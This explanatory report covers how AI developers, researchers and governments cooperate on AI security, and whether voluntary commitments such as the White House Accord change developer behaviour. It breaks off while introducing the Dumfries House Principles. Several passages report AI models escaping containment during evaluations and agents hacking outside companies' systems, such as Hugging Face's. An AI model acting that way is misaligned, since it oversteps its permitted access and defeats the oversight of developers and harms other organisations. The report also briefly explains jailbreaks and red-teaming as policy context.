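# How AI companies and academic researchers cooperate on security and safety, and whether voluntary guidelines change what developers do

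## Who cooperates on AI security, and what a voluntary guideline is

Companies that build advanced AI models, researchers who study those models, and governments cooperate on AI security and safety by exchanging information, access, money and staff. Most of this cooperation rests on voluntary guidelines, which are documents that set out how professionals or companies should behave and that no court enforces. Since 2023 the largest developers have signed several of these, some at the request of governments and some among themselves. Supporters think voluntary guidelines are the quickest way to reach common standards, because AI develops faster than legislatures act. Critics respond that companies change their behavior little when there is no penalty for breaking a promise. Others care less about the promise than about whether anyone outside the company can check that it is kept.

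### The parties

The developers that matter most here make frontier models, which are AI models that roughly match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. As of May 2026, six of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made up the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit association of large AI developers. Developers hold the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Developers also know what data went into training, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves, according to a review of AI safety research that more than 100 experts helped to prepare (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Some of this secrecy has good reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or keeping the model secure. Leading companies also run internal systems more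 capable than anything the public can use, so an outsider may be studying a model that its maker has already surpassed.

Universities have specialists in fields that an AI company may not staff, and academics whose pay does not depend on a product launch. They mainly lack money. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and by Bengio and colleagues' figures the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, which would take the largest training runs past $1 billion by 2027. Academics therefore cannot repeat the experiment when a result is surprising, as they would in most sciences.

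An external evaluator is a person or organisation that tests an AI company's models or checks its practices from outside the company. Some evaluators are academics, and others work for specialist organisations such as Apollo Research. They are skilled at testing and somewhat independent of the company, but they usually need its permission to see anything beyond the public product.

Governments have set up technical institutes, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Governments can contribute secret intelligence about weapons and attackers, and they can legislate if cooperation fails. Companies at a 2024 summit in Seoul agreed to give trusted bodies, including their home governments, details too sensitive to publish, according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Governments have more trouble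 finding technical staff, and some public institutions struggle to follow the research at all.

### Security and safety

Securing an AI system means protecting it from people who attack it. An employee who copies unreleased weights onto a private drive has caused a security failure, however the model itself behaves. Making a system safe means keeping its effects acceptable, including when nobody is attacking it. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, without any attack.

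Security and safety overlap because a capable model can be attacked and can also attack other systems. In July 2026, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, OpenAI models broke out of containment during internal evaluations and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. The incident was both a safety failure at OpenAI and a security breach at Hugging Face.

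During the clean-up, closed AI tools could not tell defenders from attackers and blocked part of the forensic work. Hugging Face therefore ran GLM 5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines to go through more than 17,000 actions. The National's *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia* (2026) attributes this account to the chipmaker Nvidia, which was promoting downloadable models at the time. Still, it is a plausible case of the two aims conflicting, with a safeguard against misuse hindering a defence.

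### What they can share

The most familiar item is the vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its makers meant to prevent. In AI the flaw is often a "jailbreak", a way of wording a request that gets around the model's restrictions. Security researchers normally report these flaws through coordinated disclosure, which means they tell the system's owner first and the public later, on an agreed schedule.

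Companies can also share signs of an attack, such as an intruder's methods or network addresses. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing signs of "adversarial distillation", according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. In adversarial distillation, a competitor trains a cheap model on an expensive model's answers without permission. The rivals had both commercial and security reasons to cooperate on this.

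Test results are another kind of information, especially those from red-teaming, which means trying to make a system fail or cause harm, with its owner's consent. If the tests reveal a dangerous capability, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, other developers have reason to want to know, because their own next model may have it too.

Companies can disclose incidents in two ways. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is continuous, runs in several directions and depends on trust. In incident reporting, a company notifies an authority after a defined event, usually because a law or order requires it. The Forum worries that companies will share less if anything they share in confidence could be reported to a regulator. This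 is a reasonable concern about how to design these systems, though the Forum is an association of the companies that would have to report.

All of this information takes effort to gather but is easy to copy. This encourages free-riding, which means benefiting from others' effort or disclosure without contributing.

Besides information, outside researchers need access to the models, sometimes deeper than a paying customer gets, and some assurance that testing will not lead to legal action. A safe harbour offers this assurance: it is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith. Researchers also need computing power, which companies can donate or governments can fund. Staff can move between organisations through secondments, joint appointments or short visits, such as a virologist spending a few weeks red-teaming a model. Cooperation also includes funding. The Frontier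 Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) records more than $10 million for research through its partnership with the AI Safety Fund, part of which paid for a test of what models know about virology.

### The ladder of guidelines

Guidelines differ in how firmly they bind. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| Rung | Addressee | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
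| Code of ethics | Individual professionals | A professional society, usually after a complaint | At worst, expulsion from the society |
| Voluntary commitment | Companies that sign | Often nobody; journalists and academics from outside | Bad publicity |
| Safety framework | The company that wrote it | Mainly the company itself | Whatever the company decides, plus bad publicity |
| Industry standard with audits | Companies that join the scheme | An independent auditor | Loss of certification or membership, or a fine if the rules provide for one |
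| Law | Every company within its scope | A public authority, and in the end the courts | Legal penalties or orders |

This ranks the measures by how strictly they are enforced and leaves open how much each one changes what developers do. A code that engineers take seriously could in principle change more decisions than a law nobody enforces.

A **code of ethics** is a statement of principles for individual professionals. The best-known one in computing belongs to an international professional society, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). In its current text, ACM (2018) asks computing professionals to make robust security a primary consideration in design, to take "extraordinary care" over risks in machine learning systems and to report signs of danger. The principles apply to anyone who works in computing, but not to companies themselves, and the ACM can discipline only its members.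 It generally expects a complaint within 180 days of the event, and its sanctions range from a letter of admonishment to expulsion. Since programmers can work without belonging to the society, expulsion harms them far less than losing a medical licence harms a doctor.

**Voluntary commitment.** This is a public promise by a company that no law obliges it to make or keep. The model for most later ones is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), in which companies made eight promises:

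1. to red-team their models, internally and with outsiders, for risks that include weapons, hacking, self-copying and bias;
2. to work toward sharing information with governments and each other about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards;
3. to protect unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders;
4. to reward outsiders who find and report vulnerabilities;
5. to develop watermarks or similar marks that let people recognise AI-generated sound and images;
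6. to publish reports on each major new model's capabilities, limits and proper uses;
7. to give priority to research on risks to society, including discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. to build AI that helps with large problems such as climate change and the early detection of cancer.

Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. An inspector could establish whether a company restricts its model weights to staff who need them for their work, but it is harder to say what would count as "empowering trust and safety teams", a phrase from the seventh promise. The scope was also narrow, since the promises at first applied only to generative models more powerful than any then on the market. The companies meant to keep the promises until regulation covered the same issues.

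Wang, Huang and colleagues note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House created no mechanism to monitor the promises. They also raise the problem of the counterfactual, which is what a company or person would have done without the guideline or promise. A developer that already red-teamed its models could keep the first promise without changing anything.

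A **safety framework** is a company's own document setting out which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It consists mainly of "if-then" commitments, which say that if a model reaches a certain level of capability, the company will take a certain step. Naming the level in advance gives outsiders a standard for judging the company's later conduct, which a general promise to be careful does not.

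The steps vary widely. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, OpenAI would halt development of a model at its "Critical" level until safeguards were adequate, and Meta would not release a model at its "High" level. Nvidia would require a detailed assessment of a model with its highest risk score, and approval from an independent committee, such as the company's own AI ethics committee. Few outsiders have assessed whether companies follow their frameworks, and there are no standardised external audits. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks, though the Seoul signatories agreed to explain any changes publicly.

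An **industry standard with audits** applies one set of rules to every company in the scheme, and an outside party checks whether each company complies. Frontier AI had no finished standard of this kind at the start of December 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working on a body that would resemble the self-regulator for US brokers and investment firms, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They hoped to launch it, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

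Such a body would be a full form of self-regulation, in which an industry writes rules and applies them to itself, with or without penalties. Voluntary commitments and safety frameworks are looser forms.

**Law.** A law binds even companies that never agreed to it. Some laws build on what companies had already begun to do voluntarily. California's SB 53, for example, sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks and incident reporting. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, imposes duties on makers of general-purpose models. The accompanying Code of Practice is voluntary but helps signatories comply with the Act, so it belongs partly in this category and partly in a less binding one. A US bill of July 2026, the Frontier Act, would go further and let the government suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

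### Timeline

- **1972:** The ACM adopts a Code of Professional Conduct, after guidelines of 1966. The ACM lists later versions from 1992 and 2018; its council adopted the present one on 22 June 2018.
- **July 2023:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI make the eight White House commitments. Within days four of them, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announce the Frontier Model Forum, as AIwire's *Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic Form Coalition for Responsible AI* (2023) relates.
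- **September 2023:** Eight more companies join the commitments, among them Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple follows in July 2024.
- **21 May 2024:** Sixteen developers, including Samsung, the French company Mistral and China's Zhipu, agree to the Seoul commitments. Each promises to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risks below its own thresholds.
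- **March 2025:** The Forum's members sign an agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* restricts to member companies.
- **29 September 2026:** President Trump and the heads of six companies sign the White House Accord, a voluntary commitment to internal controls and external audits. It has no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps On Frontier Responsibilities* (2026) points out.
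- **November 2026:** Six countries and ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, back the Paris call for AI safety and security, whose company signatories agree to some independent testing. Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments stay out, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

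## The case for companies governing themselves by agreement

Supporters of self-regulation think AI companies should write and agree on their own safety rules. They argue that developers learn of dangers before anyone else, that rules written by outsiders lag behind the technology, that one company's disaster damages the whole industry, and that a shared standard lets each company be careful without losing ground to its rivals. Few of the people behind the 2026 agreements consider self-regulation ideal. Several asked for government oversight first and accepted self-regulation when they could not get it.

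### Why developers might write good rules

Aalok Mehta directs AI research at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and once led policy on responsible AI at Google. In WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), he says that companies often have more advanced models than the public does, so "they're seeing things that we haven't seen yet", and that many of their staff genuinely worry about what they see. Outside rule-makers learn of new dangers later, mostly from the companies themselves.

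However, the first companies to learn of a risk may not be the first to act on it. The New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, uses the premise about lag in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. It argues that rules set in advance tend to prescribe too much and so slow innovation, while companies can revise a voluntary commitment as their models change. In March 2026, the White House took a similar line in a policy framework that advised Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI and favoured existing regulators and industry-led standards, according to ANSI's *National Policy Framework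 for AI Highlights Industry-led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026).

The industry caused some of the lag. The White House had drafted an executive order for a joint public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese business report. The argument that government is too slow is weaker when it comes from companies that helped slow it down.

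The third premise is about reputation. Mehta points to polls in the US and Europe in which people doubt that AI will make their lives better, and he thinks companies need public trust if people are to use their products. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned." Trouble at one company can also lead regulators to investigate others. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed incidents in which their AI agents hacked other companies' systems, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The investigation that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, disclosed on 30 September 2026 also covered other AI companies, according to the blog AI Central.

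The last premise explains why companies should agree on rules rather than each adopt its own. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), he committed Anthropic to one step immediately, giving outside evaluators permanent access on the same level as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised embedded evaluators. A company can let evaluators in on its own, but slowing down alone is much harder because rivals may overtake it.

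### Cooperation as a collective action problem

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) set out the theory behind companies governing themselves by agreement in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. All three worked for or advised OpenAI at the time. They use "responsible development" to mean taking steps to keep the risk of harm acceptably low, including testing a system, considering its social effects before release, and being willing to delay or abandon it. These steps take time and money. Customers, courts and regulators only partly reward developers for taking them, because buyers often cannot tell a safe system from an unsafe one and some of the harm falls on people who did not buy the system.

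The result can be a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each has a reason not to. Suppose two companies are about to release similar models, and each could spend three more months on testing. Each would rather they both test than both skip it, because a serious accident would hurt them both. But if only one tests, the other takes its customers in the meantime. Each may then skip the tests because it expects the other to, even if nobody at either company is reckless.

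Askell, Brundage and Hadfield list five factors that make cooperation likelier. Events since then, and a few simple cases, illustrate them:

- **High trust.** A company cooperates more readily if it is confident that others will. If independent evaluators worked permanently inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, each company would have better grounds for believing that the other really tests its models.
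- **Shared upside.** Cooperation is more attractive when everyone gains a lot from it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share signs of adversarial distillation because a copying method used against one of them may soon be used against the others.
- **Low exposure.** It helps if a company loses little when it cooperates and the others do not. Telling rivals an attacker's network address costs almost nothing even if they never return the favour, whereas holding back a finished model could cost a great deal.
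- **Low advantage.** It also helps if a company gains little by breaking ranks while the others cooperate. If large customers bought only audited models, a developer that skipped the audit would save the fee and lose the sales.
- **Shared downside.** Companies have more reason to cooperate when everyone suffers if nobody does. A series of accidents could lead to harsh laws for the whole industry.

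Companies and governments can change most of these factors. The paper recommends correcting false beliefs about how hard cooperation is (such as the idea that an arms race is inevitable), collaborating on shared research problems, opening more of AI development to oversight, and rewarding high safety standards. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how much any factor matters among real AI companies.

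Trust needs evidence, so even this argument for self-regulation requires some way of checking what companies do. It also implies that companies will find it easiest to agree on the measures that expose them least. The events of September 2026 fit this pattern. In the middle of the month, the heads of several companies endorsed slowing down, but the accord they signed at the White House on the 29th contained nothing about pace, as the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus pointed out in Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*.

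### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-backed body that would test the most powerful AI models before their release. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the US brokers' self-regulator, which a federal agency supervises. According to The Straits Times, Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money, because the body would have to pay for top technical staff and large amounts of computing power.

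Google, OpenAI and Anthropic took up the idea and at first wanted federal oversight. After the executive order stalled, the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government stepped in any further, 李 writes. They then went ahead without the government, under the tentative name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would have four main functions:

1. to support testing of models by third parties before release;
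2. to set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
3. to specify how companies should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made;
4. to certify independent auditors.

It is safest to treat the Authority as a plan. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working on a standards body with Google and Anthropic, but most of the detail comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information later that month. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the Authority had not launched by then and that nobody had set out its enforcement powers.

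The working group was still discussing who should lead it. The people it was considering for senior posts included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump White House; Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet approached all of them.

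Its members also disagreed about whether the Authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing. Some members doubted that the Center had the resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted the Authority to add its own tests, but they had not settled how the two bodies would divide the work.

It was also unsettled which developers the standards would cover. The Authority would set the benchmarks used to decide which models need evaluation. The founders did not expect the first round to include Meta or many developers of open models (those whose weights anyone can download), though such a developer could come under the standards later if its models became capable enough.

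### The White House Accord

The second vehicle already exists. It is a signed, 308-word text that President Trump published on his social network, Truth Social, on 29 September 2026 as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

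Trump signed the Accord along with the heads of Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and xAI (Elon Musk), Amodei for Anthropic, Huang for Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, so the Accord does not cover two members of the Frontier Model Forum.

The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four "layers of controls and audits":

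1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work and has problems fixed;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
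4. an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the arrangement, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The Accord's signatories "believe" that each company "should" implement the layers, which is softer than the "mandates" and "must" in the Tribune's own summary. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the US government, objects to "believe" and "should" because nobody can show that a company has broken a statement of belief. He finds "will" only where the companies say they will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. In the firmer closing lines, the signatories state that "each of our companies are committed to doing this",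 whether or not a law requires it, according to the Truth Social text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

The Accord has no deadlines or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Mehta and Cato both describe an indirect way the law might still enforce it. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, and a company that publicly promises an audit and then skips it has arguably deceived its customers. This would work best for a clear failure, such as having no outside auditor. Proving that a company's controls were not "robust" would be much harder, because the Accord does not define the word. Cato also asks whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action, and worries that such vague terms give the government too much freedom to punish companies it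 dislikes.

The signatories disagreed about how much they had achieved. Zuckerberg called the Accord "a significant positive step", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Earlier that month, he had argued for regulating every frontier developer in the US, with mandatory transparency and outside audits.

### Objections and replies

Many critics object that the largest companies are writing rules for everyone else. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but questions who should write them, who is allowed to take part and "whose interests the rules are protecting". AI Central makes a similar argument about the Accord, which says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress did so, the signatories would already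 comply, while smaller competitors would have to pay for teams and audits they lack. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has also described the big developers' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors.

Defenders can reply that the rules would apply only to frontier models, which few small companies make. Cato adds that developers may choose their own auditors under the Accord, and that the auditors need no government licence, which avoids the usual problems of state-run licensing. But Cato concedes that smaller companies were not included in the negotiations and may later have to accept the result. The defenders' reply also depends on the threshold for frontier models, which the Standards Authority would set under the current plan. The founders could ease this concern by giving smaller developers a vote on the threshold, but they had not decided how membership would work.

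Another complaint is that the Accord adds nothing to existing practice. AI Central asserts that every signatory already runs all four layers. Mehta agrees that the Accord builds on steps companies had taken voluntarily, but he also sees new measures in it. AI Central gives no company-by-company evidence, and its claim about external audits seems too strong. Many developers hire outsiders to test what a model can do, but the Accord calls for an outsider to assess whether the company's controls work. Standardised audits of that kind did not exist when Bengio and colleagues reviewed the field earlier in 2026. The objection is more persuasive for the other three layers, where the best reply is that a public promise makes it more embarrassing, and perhaps legally riskier, to dismantle a safety team later.

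李 reports that some people in the industry fear the Standards Authority will become a barrier to entry and that open-model developers will have little say in its standards. But if the standards do not cover these developers, companies in the scheme bear costs that some competitors avoid, which undermines the promise that each can be careful without falling behind. Extending the rules to any model above a capability threshold would address this problem but make those fears more pressing. A voluntary scheme also cannot force a newcomer to join. Cato suggests that courts might come to treat the Accord's practices as the normal standard of care, even for companies that never signed, but admits that this would take time.

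Finally, critics say the companies are free to decide what safety means. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The law professor Kimberlee Weatherall called the Accord "deeply unimpressive" for similar reasons. The Accord also does not specify a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

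The Standards Authority could fill some of these gaps, since it plans to certify auditors and spell out how companies should keep their promises. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to concern about risk by founding another organisation. A practical obstacle is that Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord but are not among the Authority's founders, and Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, preferring that each company take responsibility for its own products.

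## The case that guidelines without enforcement change little

Sceptics doubt that a written principle changes much when nobody enforces it. They made this case years before the agreements of 2026, mostly about the "AI ethics" principles that companies, governments and universities were then publishing in large numbers. The argument has five premises:

1. The principles are too vague to tell a developer what to do.
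2. They conflict with one another, and nothing in them settles which should win.
3. Nobody checks whether companies follow them.
4. A company that breaks them loses nothing.
5. Publishing them can delay laws that would bind.

The first four support the conclusion that guidelines change little, and the last suggests that they may do harm. The argument also assumes that rules work mainly through checks and penalties, which isn't always true. An engineer who wants to act well but isn't sure how might follow an unenforced guideline because it is useful, though a vague one would help her little.

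Luke Munn stated the sceptical view bluntly in the title of his 2022 paper, *The Uselessness of AI Ethics*. An earlier, more detailed version of the argument relied on a comparison with medicine.

### What medicine has and AI lacks

By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI. Many had converged on a set that resembles the four classic principles of medical ethics (respect for the patient's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice). The resemblance gave the AI principles some credibility, since the medical ones have shaped practice for decades. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Brent Mittelstadt (2019) argues that medical principles work because of four supporting conditions, and that AI development has none of them.

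Doctors and patients broadly share the aim of protecting the patient's health, and doctors have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. An AI company owes its main duty to shareholders, and it may never have dealt with the people its system affects, such as a job applicant whom the system screens out. Mittelstadt argues that although hospitals also have to balance their books, strict regulation limits how far they can do so at the patient's expense.

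Medicine also has a long professional history, in which scandals led to new rules. Nazi experiments on prisoners led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947. The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, prompted a federal research law in 1974 and the Belmont Report on research ethics in 1978. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable precedents. They rarely see the people they harm, and a model's bias may result from dozens of choices that different teams made about data and training.

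AI also has few tested methods for applying principles. Hospital staff seldom reason directly from a principle such as autonomy; they follow procedures that ethics committees and professional boards have developed and revised over time. Mittelstadt points out that people who agree on a principle may not agree on the rules derived from it. Everyone may endorse fairness, for example, and still disagree about what a hiring tool must do, so each step from principle to rule needs its own justification.

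Finally, doctors are accountable for negligence because they can be sued for malpractice and lose their licence, whereas most software engineers have no licence. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) concludes from this that it is unclear on whom anyone could impose the standards.

The comparison has limits. Medicine has all four supports at once, so its success doesn't show which of them are effective, or whether AI would need them all. Since 2019, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 have also introduced some accountability for companies, though not for individual engineers. Still, the Tuskegee study helps the sceptics' case more than Mittelstadt suggests. It ran until 1972, even though the Nuremberg Code, a clear and famous statement of principle, had existed for a quarter of a century.

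### Vagueness and conflict

Thilo Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) compared 21 major guidelines, ranging from 75 words (Microsoft's) to more than 100,000 (from the engineers' association IEEE). The journal version covers 22, the number given in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. Privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17 of the 21. Hagendorff noticed that the most common topics were ones for which engineers already had technical fixes, yet only two guidelines contained any technical explanation, and those two contained little.

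Only four of the 21 guidelines discussed certifying AI products and only two discussed protecting whistleblowers, which are among the few topics that bear directly on whether anyone keeps the other promises. Only one dealt with AI's less visible burdens, such as energy use and the labor of people who label data, and only one dealt with democratic control of AI. Hagendorff also found no discussion of existential threats. That seems too strong, because the Asilomar AI Principles, one of the 21, call for planning against existential risks.

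Hagendorff asks whether the guidelines affect decisions and answers, "No, most often not." But his approach is theoretical, so his comparison is better evidence of what the guidelines contain than of their effects.

People who sign the same fairness principle may apply it differently, because measures of fairness can conflict. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, recounts the case of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. To see how the measures can conflict, suppose 50 of 100 people in group A will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in group B. In each group, a tool flags 80% of the future reoffenders, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend. By those two measures it treats the groups alike, but it wrongly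 flags 10 of the 50 people in group A who would not reoffend (20%) and only 4 of the 80 in group B (5%). When groups reoffend at different rates, no tool that makes mistakes and catches anyone can equalise all three measures, so someone has to choose which ones to prioritise.

Principles also conflict with each other. Checking a hiring tool for racial bias usually means collecting data on applicants' race, but the principle of privacy weighs against collecting it. As Mittelstadt notes, the principles have no accepted order of priority.

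Neither vagueness nor conflict between principles makes guidelines useless on its own. Laws often use vague phrases such as "reasonable care", and courts decide what they mean case by case. Medical principles conflict whenever a patient refuses treatment that would save her life, and hospitals have procedures for that. How serious these problems are therefore depends heavily on whether someone has the job of interpreting the guidelines.

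### Checks and penalties

Under the definition Rost takes from the political scientist Mark Bovens, a company is accountable if outsiders can see what it does (information), it has to justify itself before a competent body (debate), and that body can impose consequences (judgment). In Rost's assessment, the US regulator of medical devices meets all three conditions. It reviews devices before sale and collects reports of harm, its advisory committees question the evidence in public, and it can order a recall.

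Most voluntary guidelines for AI come with only partial checks on whether companies follow them. Outside researchers have scored companies on their promises to the White House, but they could score only what the companies had made public, and no company had to respond to the researchers.

A company that breaks a voluntary commitment can still lose customers or staff, and the Federal Trade Commission may treat a broken public promise as deception. Mittelstadt accepts that reputation matters but thinks it restrains a company only while the public is paying attention. Signing, meanwhile, requires no sacrifice and immediately increases trust in the company.

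The evidence he cites on this comes mostly from other fields. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical conduct. Codes had an effect only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. An experiment likewise found that the ACM's code had little effect on software engineers' decisions. The meta-analysis supports the sceptics on unenforced codes, but it leaves open the possibility that a company can change behaviour by enforcing its own rules, without a court.

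### Delay and "ethics washing"

Hagendorff and Mittelstadt worry that company principles give legislators a reason to delay regulation. Neither identifies a law that a guideline delayed, and doing so would be hard without knowing when the law would otherwise have passed. The later evidence is mixed. The EU went from an expert group's voluntary guidelines in 2019 to a binding AI Act in 2024. In the US, the White House decided in 2026 to let three developers set standards first. That looks more like delay, although the White House's plan for a joint regulator had already stalled.

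Critics call the worst cases ethics washing, which means using ethical language to win trust or delay regulation without intending to change what the company does. It differs from sincere but weak rules in intent, though the two can look identical on paper. A vague text or a missed promise therefore proves little about intent, because a well-meaning company with poor rules would probably produce both.

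Better evidence of insincerity would be something that a sincere company is unlikely to do. Internal messages showing that executives wrote a guideline to head off a particular bill would come close to proof. Private lobbying against a law that required what the company had promised in public would also be strong evidence, as would principles that no employee had the budget or authority to apply. By contrast, a company that delays a profitable product because of its own rule has shown that the rule affects its decisions. Public support for regulation is harder to interpret, since a large developer may want rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

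Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed the joint regulator and then signed the White House Accord, which has no penalties. This is poor evidence of ethics washing, because he had argued openly, rather than hiding his view, that each company is responsible for releasing its products safely. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that he also said labs should be shut down if they cannot make their models safe. He may still be wrong about what voluntary rules achieve.

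### What unenforced guidelines might still do

Lundgren disagrees with the sceptics in *In Defense of Ethical Guidelines* (2023). A guideline could matter in at least three ways even if it carries no penalties of its own.

A voluntary guideline can shape later law. The preamble to the EU's AI Act refers to the expert group's 2019 guidelines, and California's SB 53 builds on safety frameworks that companies first wrote voluntarily. This is probably the best-supported reply to the sceptics, but it also partly supports their case, because the guideline gets its force from the law that follows.

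Guidelines can also give employees grounds to object. An engineer's objection is stronger if it cites the company's published rules rather than personal dislike. Mittelstadt finds some hope in the protests at Google in 2018, when staff objected to a Pentagon contract and to secret work on a censored search engine for China. But Google published its AI principles only after the protest over the Pentagon contract, so that protest can't have relied on them. Staff did invoke the principles over the search engine, largely to complain that the project had gone ahead anyway. Mittelstadt adds that employees who put the public's interest before the company's often suffer serious personal consequences, which makes the lack of whistleblower protection a serious gap.

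The third possibility is that people make a vague guideline more specific over time, as doctors did. Mittelstadt assumes in his own proposals that this can happen. He wants case studies of real systems to build up precedents, independent ethical audits, and licences for developers of high-risk AI, perhaps starting with systems such as facial recognition for the police. He also wants ethics to address companies and their business models as well as individual engineers. Some principles would take more work than others to make specific.

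### The Dumfries House Principles

In September 2026 King Charles III brought AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland to see whether they could agree on a set of principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that promotes transatlantic dialogue, then ran confidential talks and published the result on 4 December, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). Participants came from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, among others. In brief, the ten principles are:

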